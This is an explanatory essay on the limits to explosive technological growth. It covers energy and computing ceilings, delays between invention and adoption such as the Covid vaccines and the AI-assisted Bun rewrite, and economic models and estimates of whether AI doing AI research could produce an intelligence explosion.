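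To use all that energy for computing, the machine would have to turn its matter into something like a thermonuclear explosion, at about a billion degrees. Lloyd also estimates that a computer made of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform at most about 10^40 operations per second. It would have to be almost perfectly reversible, because erasing one bit per operation at room temperature would release over 160 times as much heat as the Earth receives in sunlight.

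At the pace of Moore's law, computers would take 250 years to reach the higher limit, though Lloyd thinks it highly unlikely that the trend will last that long. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* later derived limits a thousand times lower for computers that do many operations at once and a billion times lower for those that do them one after another. If computing power doubles every two years, even the billionfold difference brings the date forward by only sixty years.

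### Sunlight and waste heat

Murphy puts humanity's energy use at 18 terawatts (trillion watts). About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, roughly 9,600 times as much. Energy use has grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year over the past century. If it kept growing at 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold every century, humanity would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years and the entire output of the Sun in about 1,300.

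If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the first of these limits in 13 years. The table shows how much sooner each limit would be reached under faster growth, counting from the date of each estimate (2022 to 2025).

| Ceiling | Doublings left | At the recent pace | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of ordinary chips | 8 | 21 years | 8 years | 8 months |
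| Landauer's limit, at ten bits per operation | 22 | 58 years | 22 years | 22 months |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 400 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's entire output | 44 | 1,300 years | 44 years | 44 months |

Energy use would still have a limit with nuclear fusion, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become hotter to radiate more. Murphy calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

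Waste heat alone would cause serious warming much earlier. By Murphy's equation, it would warm the Earth by 2°C once energy use had grown about 216-fold, which takes fewer than eight doublings. This figure applies mainly to nuclear power and energy brought from space. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Moving industry off the planet would avoid this warming, but the Sun's output would still limit energy use.

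### Can the economy grow without more energy?

Murphy argues that economic growth must end too. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year. Roughly 2 points of that came from using more energy and 1 from producing more value per unit of energy. Once energy use stops growing, all further growth has to come from better efficiency or from activities that need few physical resources, such as counselling or trading art.

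Suppose that half the economy depends on physical resources when their use stops growing. If the whole economy continues to grow by 2.3 per cent a year, the physical share falls to 5 per cent after a century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes. Murphy considers this impossible, because everyone needs these things and their supply is limited. If they were that cheap, one person could buy them all and raise the price.

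The step about prices is doubtful. Air is essential and limited in supply, yet it is free. Anyone who tried to buy up a cheap necessity would drive up its price while buying and would probably lose money when selling. A necessity becomes expensive when people want more of it than there is, not simply because its supply is fixed. If a stable population had enough food and energy, both could remain a small part of a much richer economy.

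When growth ends also depends heavily on how small the physical part of the economy can become. If it can't fall below a quarter of the total, as in one of Murphy's examples, the economy can double only once after energy use stops growing. If it can fall to 1 per cent, the economy can grow 50-fold, which takes 170 years at 2.3 per cent a year. Murphy calls the choice of a quarter arbitrary.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as growth. Economists measure growth by value, so a better medicine or film counts even if making it takes no more energy than before. Murphy accepts that innovation and improvements in quality could continue after what he calls quantitative growth ends. So although the limit on energy is firm, it does not set a date for the end of technological progress.

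### Kurzweil and the ultimate limits

Kurzweil expects no trouble from the limits of matter and energy in this century. He wrote in 2001 that they would become an issue "within a couple of centuries". He expected computation to keep growing exponentially until then, and to stop growing only when intelligence had filled the universe.

His own formula for computing meets physical obstacles much sooner. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, the $1,000 machine it predicts for 2049, with the capacity of all human brains, would use about 570 kilowatts at room temperature. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost more than the machine in less than a day, so the forecast needs reversible computing or extremely cheap energy. If $1,000 buys a kilogram of computer, the same formula passes Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter in about 2075 and his higher limit in about 2090. Kurzweil's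 statement about this century may still be true of all the matter and energy within reach, but not of computing power per dollar if that follows his formula.

Expansion into space could not keep exponential growth going forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that people or their machines could reach grows at most as the cube of time. After a century of expansion at the speed of light, that volume would be growing by 3 per cent a year, and after a thousand years by only 0.3 per cent.

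### Infinite growth and long bursts

The ceilings rule out computing or energy use becoming infinite or growing exponentially forever. But a forecaster could predict growth up to a ceiling instead of a singularity and barely change the date. Suppose energy use grew hyperbolically and was due to become infinite in 40 years. It would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth, 9,600 times today's use, only about a day and a half before that date.

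The physical limits also leave room for a long burst of very fast growth. Forethought estimates that AI chips could use about 300,000 times as much energy as they do now if people collected far more sunlight on Earth and devoted a larger share of it to AI. Together with the three-millionfold gain in efficiency up to Landauer's limit, this would allow almost a trillion times as much computing, or about 40 doublings. The burst would last about 40 years at one doubling a year, or a little over three years at one doubling a month.

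Forethought estimates that better software might add another trillionfold gain. This figure is much less certain, because no known law of physics caps software the way Landauer's limit caps chips. Forethought compares the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime with an assumed 10^29 for training a future AI model, then adds a guess about how far software could surpass the brain. It also warns that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reached any of these limits.

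## Could an invention be put to use within months or days?

Even a technology far below its physical ceiling takes time to reach its users. Someone has to design it, run experiments, test the result, build equipment to make it, get permission to sell it, and persuade people to change how they work. Suppose that all this takes ten years:

| Step | Years (invented for illustration) |
|---|---|
| Design | 1 |
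| Experiments | 2 |
| Testing | 3 |
| Construction | 2 |
| Approval | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 |

If AI does the research (the design and the experiments) a thousand times faster, those three years shrink to about 26 hours. The other steps still take seven years, so the whole path takes about seven years instead of ten.

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. If a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

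1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p = 0.3 and s = 1,000, that is 1.43 times. Infinitely fast research would give almost exactly the same result.

To get from ten years to one month, the whole path has to become 120 times faster, and to get to three days, about 1,200 times. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another, so overlapping them also saves time:

| Change to the ten-year path | Time from idea to use |
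|---|---|
| Research 10 times faster | 7.3 years |
| Research 1,000 times faster | 7 years |
| The same, with construction during testing | 5 years |
| The same, with every remaining step 10 times faster | 6 months |
| The same, with every remaining step 60 times faster | 1 month |

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. People disagree about how far the remaining steps can shrink.

### What sets the pace

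The real durations vary enormously:

| Step | Example | Usual or actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Human cells dividing in a dish | About a day |
| Experiments | One generation of spring wheat in a field | About 4 months |
| Testing | Large trial of a new drug | 1 to 4 years |
| Construction | Making an advanced chip in a finished factory | 3 months or more |
| Construction | TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona | About 3½ years |
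| Approval | American review of a new drug | 6 to 10 months |
| Approval | SunZia, a power line in the American Southwest | 17 years from proposal to start of building |
| Adoption | Training an electrician | 4 to 5 years |

Biology sets some of these times, though people can shorten them a little. Plant breeders get six generations of spring wheat a year by keeping the lamps on for 22 hours a day and harvesting the seed early. This halves the time per generation, but a sixtyfold reduction would require wheat to ripen in two days.

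A device that needs a newly designed advanced chip cannot reach its users within a month, because making the chip takes more than a thousand manufacturing steps. This would be true even if the design took a minute and a factory could start immediately.

Law and negotiation account for most of SunZia's delay. A government could shorten such delays without new technology, though the people who live along the route would be somewhat worse off. Builders can also avoid the slow steps. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days. It used an existing building and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full connection to the grid. But other companies had already spent years building the factories that made the chips.

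### The Covid-19 vaccines

Moderna, an American company, designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. The American authorities allowed its use about eleven months later.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| First batch, safety checks and preparation for a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| First trials in people, until the large trial began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
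| Large trial, until Moderna applied for authorisation | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| Official review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so a computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time.

Moderna saved far more time by overlapping the other steps. Companies usually finish one trial before they pay for the next, and wait for good results before they manufacture on a large scale. Moderna started its second trial while it was still following volunteers from the first. The American government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and would have had to throw them away if the trial had failed.

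Other waits were harder to avoid. Volunteers in the large trial received two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted infections from two weeks after the second. They then had to wait for people to catch the virus. Among about 30,000 volunteers, 196 fell ill, 185 of whom had received a placebo. The virus was spreading fast in the United States that autumn, so the result came sooner. The regulator also wanted at least half the volunteers to have been observed for two months after their last dose, in case side effects appeared.

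Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that approving such vaccines took nine months and arguably should have taken about two. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first injection to its authorisation. But in any such trial, 42 days would pass before the first infection counted, so a two-month schedule would have left less than three weeks for everything else. To finish in two months, researchers would have had to infect volunteers deliberately, or officials would have had to allow the vaccine before anyone knew how well it worked. Either choice might have saved many lives, but the second would have meant accepting more uncertainty rather than getting the same knowledge faster.

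The eleven-month figure also excludes the work that made a two-day design possible. Researchers had shown in 1990 that mRNA, the molecule in the vaccine, could make an animal's cells produce a chosen protein. Others had learned from a related virus how to keep the crucial protein in the right shape. Counted from 1990, the interval is thirty years. Vaccination also spread slowly in poor countries. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

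### Rewriting software in days

Programmers avoid most of these waits because they can test a program in minutes and send it to users over the internet. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Sumner wanted to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. Sumner thought three engineers would have needed about a year to do this by hand. In May 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude did it in 11 days, with Sumner supervising, at a cost of about $165,000.

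Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another corrected them. The two reviewers saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong. Bun already had tests with more than a million checks, written in a language that the translation did not affect. The copies could therefore keep correcting their work until every test passed.

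The speed also removed some of the usual work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because other programmers keep adding features to the old version and the new one has to catch up. Programmers add few features in 11 days, so there is less catching up to do. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this effect, since it assumes that speeding up one step leaves the others unchanged.

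After the new version passed the tests, Sumner held back the release while the team completed eleven rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced, mostly where similar-looking code behaved differently in the two languages. On 19 July, before Bun's own full release, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that the new Bun was already running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, apparently on millions of devices. If Claude Code adopted it around then, wide use came 77 days after the work began, and the translation took a seventh of that time.

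The new Bun reached its users quickly, but it was not an invention in the full sense. Claude had the old Bun as an exact description of what the new one should do, and Bun's users did not have to learn anything new. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Still, a year's work was reduced to less than three months' work, including the reviews. Programmers can also describe many other useful projects precisely enough to test them automatically.

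### Many flaws, few repairs

AI has also sped up the search for vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let attackers in. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found less than 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in one academic test at the start of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used such models to look for vulnerabilities in important software since April 2026.

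Repairs have lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. Kevin Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. After seven months, the project had produced 37,966 findings. Of the 5,276 in Anthropic's public register that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn, only 217 were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers but were not marked as fixed, and 193 had not yet been sent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the project had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

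People have to check each finding before they can fix the flaw. By October, Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and the company called human checking its bottleneck. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which left the checking to them. Many maintainers are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. He confirmed six, all of low severity.

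Some of the supposed flaws do not exist, so the count exaggerates how slow repair is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the public register leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. But neither point explains why open-source maintainers had so few recorded fixes after seven months.

AI could also write the repairs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested two leading models of mid-2026 on six difficult vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known attack and did not wrongly change anything else the program did. Few repairs succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the attacks, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Later models may well do better, but Claude had tests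 that specified what the finished version of Bun should do, whereas a vulnerability is usually something that a program's existing tests failed to catch.

### Replacing encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption standards without those weaknesses already existed. NIST, the American standards agency, had asked for new encryption methods in 2016 to protect against future quantum computers, and published the first finished standards in August 2024.

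The two companies had the strongest AI models and knew about the problem before the public did. They still expect to take until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards, although critical systems will move earlier. The move could therefore finish almost seven months after the announcement and nearly three years after the standards.

An organisation that changes its encryption has to find every program and device that uses the old method. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can drop the old one, and some older equipment needs replacing. Faster programming speeds up only part of this work.

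But the companies had planned to finish several years from now. They could bring the date forward so far only because much of the old timetable reflected priorities rather than necessity. Greg Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the American National Security Agency has also asked operators of national security systems to speed up their switch, ahead of a deadline on 1 January. An emergency can shorten adoption considerably, as it did with the vaccines, but an organisation can give this kind of priority to only a few projects at a time.

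### How much more intelligence would help

Amodei expects AI to transform medicine, but he rejects the idea that it would do so within days. He argues that more intelligence helps little when something else limits progress, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force with too few planes. A laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow, for example, gains little from another brilliant biologist. He expects AI to bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could bring a century's progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not all will succeed the first time.

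His optimism rests largely on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give biologists new ways to measure or alter living things. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of experiments does. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

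The example is weaker than it looks because part of the 25-year delay came from missing data. In the 1980s biologists had seen only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They learned in the 2000s that it was a defence, after reading enough viral genomes to notice matching sequences. A cleverer biologist in 1987 would not have had those genomes, though better reasoning might still have saved some of the time.

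Amodei's argument about clinical trials is stronger. Many trials are large because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Doctors can recruit a smaller group sooner, but they still have to observe each patient until the effect appears, which for ageing could take decades. Even Amodei's hopeful estimate is about a year from start to finish for a drug that clearly works, and he expects researchers to need a few tries.

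Narayanan and Kapoor are much less hopeful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Both improve through practice, but engineers spent more than two decades on the cars because a mistake on the road can kill someone. They could move the cars to harder conditions only after the cars had proved safe in easier ones.

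A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why tests on old data cannot always replace real use. The tool had seemed accurate when its makers tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was an excellent clue in old records but useless for warning a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

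The two also argue that much of what organisations know is in people's heads, so AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company. They cite a survey from August 2024, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the survey is a poor guide to present use, but it does show that many people can try a technology before they use it regularly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on AI are, and should be, outside the AI systems themselves.

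In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei he suspected that people blame slow diffusion when the real trouble is that AI cannot yet do the work. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, even though a new employee may need months to learn the job. An AI model could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Amodei replied that large firms adopt even an easy tool such as Claude Code many months after start-ups do, because it first has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

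*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a stronger version of Patel's view, in which very capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. If so, the decades that factories needed to reorganise around electric motors would be a poor precedent, because an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. An AI model can draft the new procedures and legal paperwork, but it cannot make a board agree to them, and some people may refuse. The paper mentions new regulation and organised opposition to AI as further causes of delay.

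New companies could avoid reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start. They would still have to win customers from older firms, which might take years in banking or medicine but perhaps only weeks for an online service.

### Simulation, robots and parallel trials

People who expect shorter intervals also hope that AI will remove slow physical steps. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example so far. Biologists used to spend months or years in the laboratory working out one shape, and AlphaFold can often predict one in minutes. But it was trained on roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had published over about fifty years. Nobody has a comparable record of how thousands of drugs affect the whole human body, so simulations of patients will be harder to trust.

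Researchers can shorten a medical trial by measuring an early sign of success instead of the final result, but this can go badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave certain heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, about two and a half times as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. AI may find more reliable early signs, but researchers will have to check each one against a slow trial at least once.

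Robots can take over the steps that are delayed until a person is available. A laboratory worker is present for about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a robot that works at the same speed without stopping does the job about four times faster. A quicker robot would save even more time, but neither robot would make the cells divide sooner.

Researchers can also run more trials at once. Suppose a trial takes a year and each candidate drug has a 10 per cent chance of success. Testing one candidate after another would take ten years on average to produce a success. Testing 44 at once would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success after a year, if their chances are independent. This would cost far more and need many more patients, and the wait would still be at least a year.

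Parallel work can still speed up progress without shortening the interval. If companies start ten times as many drug projects and each takes seven years, then after seven years ten times as many drugs reach patients annually. The interval matters more when each invention depends on experience with the last. If each of ten inventions needs a year of use before anyone can design the next, the series takes ten years, no matter how many researchers or AI models are available.

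## Could AI that does research make progress accelerate again?

AI that does research could make inventions more frequent, although it can't make wheat ripen sooner. Alexander allowed for this when he argued that acceleration had ended around 1960. If money can buy such AI, wealth can again lead to more invention, and invention to more wealth, without population growth.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the core of the argument in 1965, in a passage quoted in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics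 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that certainty. If further improvements get harder faster than the designers get better, each machine may take longer to improve on itself than its predecessor did, despite being a better designer.

### The threshold

The ideas equation shows where the balance lies. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers, and let A be the efficiency of that software. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so the number of researchers, L, is proportional to A. The equation then becomes

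growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ−β)

Extra researchers raise the growth rate through λ, and harder problems lower it through β. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If β is larger, growth slows, even though AI does all the research.

Suppose the growth rate starts at one doubling a year, or 0.69 a year compounded continuously. The table shows the years needed to reach each level of improvement.

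| Improvement in software | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 32-fold | 3.6 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.4 | 10 | 22 |
| A million-fold | 6.8 | 20 | 108 |
| Infinite | 7.2 | never | never |

With a difference of 0.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after a little over seven years, or 1/(0.2 × 0.69). With a difference of −0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

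Kendiukhov's model is more extreme because it has no term for problems getting harder, which makes λ − β equal to 1. People design AI until it becomes as intelligent as they are, and then AI takes over the design work. If people start 100 times ahead and AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months, AI catches up in ten years and becomes infinitely intelligent about two years later. Kendiukhov offers these numbers only as an illustration, and also shows that the outcome depends heavily on how the growth rate changes with the designer's intelligence. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of that intelligence, AI's intelligence follows a double exponential like Kurzweil's and stays finite at every date.

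No real process could follow the hyperbolic formula to its end. In the 0.2 column, software becomes a trillion times better about ten days before the infinite date. Forethought guesses that this is how much room for improvement is left. The gain takes 40 doublings, and the last 20 take five months. But a company has to train a new model before the model can do any research, and training a large one takes weeks or months, so training time would limit the speed of progress well before the infinite date.

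The exponents λ and β need not stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts". If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. If training has two necessary steps and AI speeds up only one, the other soon takes up nearly all the training time.

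### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The equation above assumes that AI does all the research. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined economies in which machines gradually take over more tasks. They stressed that rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain explosive growth while progress in other essential tasks remains slow. As machines make everything else cheap, the tasks that improve slowly take up a growing share of total cost and eventually limit overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

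Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applied the idea to AI research itself. The usual models treat a large enough crowd of weak researchers as equal to one great one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the task-based model, therefore, some tasks are beyond AI however many copies a company runs, and even unlimited AI labour can multiply total research by at most

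(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Here h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, so AI that does half of them can at most double research, and AI that does 90 per cent can raise it at most tenfold. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers, the limits are about sixfold and 370-fold. An explosion therefore doesn't require complete automation, but the human share has to keep shrinking fast enough.

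To estimate how fast the work that only people can do is shrinking, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If longer tasks are always harder for AI, and research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli finds that AI is taking over tasks about three and a half times as fast as an explosion requires.

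That margin may be too generous. The estimate relies on 96 test tasks, mostly in software, and assumes that a task's difficulty depends on its length. But a ten-minute decision about which line of research to abandon may be harder to automate than a week of routine programming.

The model also requires AI to run on less and less computing power, because otherwise a company that automates more tasks has to divide the same computers among them. For an explosion, each doubling of research must more than double AI's efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year while research labour rises about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, which only just meets the requirement.

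Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from the plausible range of each input. AI met both requirements in 49 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The runs are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on gains in efficiency. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

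### Estimates for software

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history, because when research effort grows steadily, a technology grows λ/β times as fast. If the ratio is above 1, λ exceeds β. For the American economy, Jones's figure of 3 for β, with λ at 1, gives a ratio of a third. For computer chips the ratio is about 5, since the number of transistors doubled 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. So if better chips had produced proportionally more chip researchers, the 18-fold fall in those researchers' productivity would not have prevented an explosion.

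For software, most of the evidence comes from two organisations. Tom Davidson wrote two reports for Forethought, one with Daniel Eth and one with Thomas Houlden. At Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho analysed chess programs, and Ho and Parker Whitfill later analysed language models and computer vision. Tadepalli collected the results:

| Estimate | Software | Ratio | Range |
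|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

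These ratios are all far above the one for the whole economy, so software is a much better candidate for runaway progress than technology in general. But four of the six ranges include values below 1. If λ is 1, the hyperbolic column in the earlier table corresponds to a ratio of 1.25 and the slowing column to 0.83, which are almost exactly the central estimates for computer vision and chess. The published estimates are therefore compatible with a millionfold improvement taking either seven years or more than a century.

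A ratio just above 1 would also not produce a sudden explosion. With Tadepalli's 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4 per cent less time than the last. Starting from one doubling a year, the formula reaches infinity after 22 years.

Much of the uncertainty is about how fast AI software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about sixfold. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1.5-fold gain implies a ratio of 0.4, a threefold gain a ratio of 1, a sixfold gain a ratio of 1.6, and a tenfold gain a ratio of 2.1.

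Outsiders usually calculate efficiency as the improvement that computing power does not explain, but companies have published little about their computing since 2024. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms. It also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations and that outside estimates of its training computation have typically been too high. If other companies' figures are similar, the higher estimates of efficiency are more likely to be right. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

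### Researchers and experiments

AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's training runs for its released models took only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, usually several times. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

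How much this matters depends on whether good ideas can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, research labour substitutes easily for computing power. In the other, it hardly does, because researchers have to test ideas on AI models as large as the best current ones, and those experiments become more expensive as the AI models grow.

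Intermediate cases are also possible. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Ten times as much labour then produces about 3.5 times as much progress if computing stays fixed. This would multiply the ratios in the table by 0.55, leaving Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models at 1.04 and every other central estimate below 1. Those who expect an explosion can answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. This is true of small experiments, but not of the crucial ones if they must always be as large as the chips allow.

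Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some advances may therefore help only those with far more computing power than before. In the extreme case, a company that stopped adding chips would gain nothing from better algorithms.

History is a poor guide here because the leading companies roughly tripled both their number of researchers and their computing power for experiments each year. Since both grew together, it is hard to tell which produced the progress. The data also includes nothing like an AI workforce that grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays fixed.

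Companies could also increase their computing power. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and the revenue of AI companies has roughly tripled each year. This is the loop from wealth to researchers, with money directly buying the computing power that AI researchers run on. But it requires building factories and power lines and resolving planning disputes, so it is slower than a loop that involves only software. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

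### Speed-ups inside AI companies

AI companies now use their own models heavily. Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies publish how much of their research AI performs. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Claude led more than 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures measure how much work the companies give to AI, but not how much sooner they get results.

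Estimates of AI's effect on researchers vary widely. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported that it had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from the same spring, estimated that AI had made engineering work 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. People are poor judges of their own speed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

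For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

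The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors'. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

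Tadepalli disputes the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. This computing power is separate from the training computation that METR ruled out. Under the formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. After including the growth in research computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

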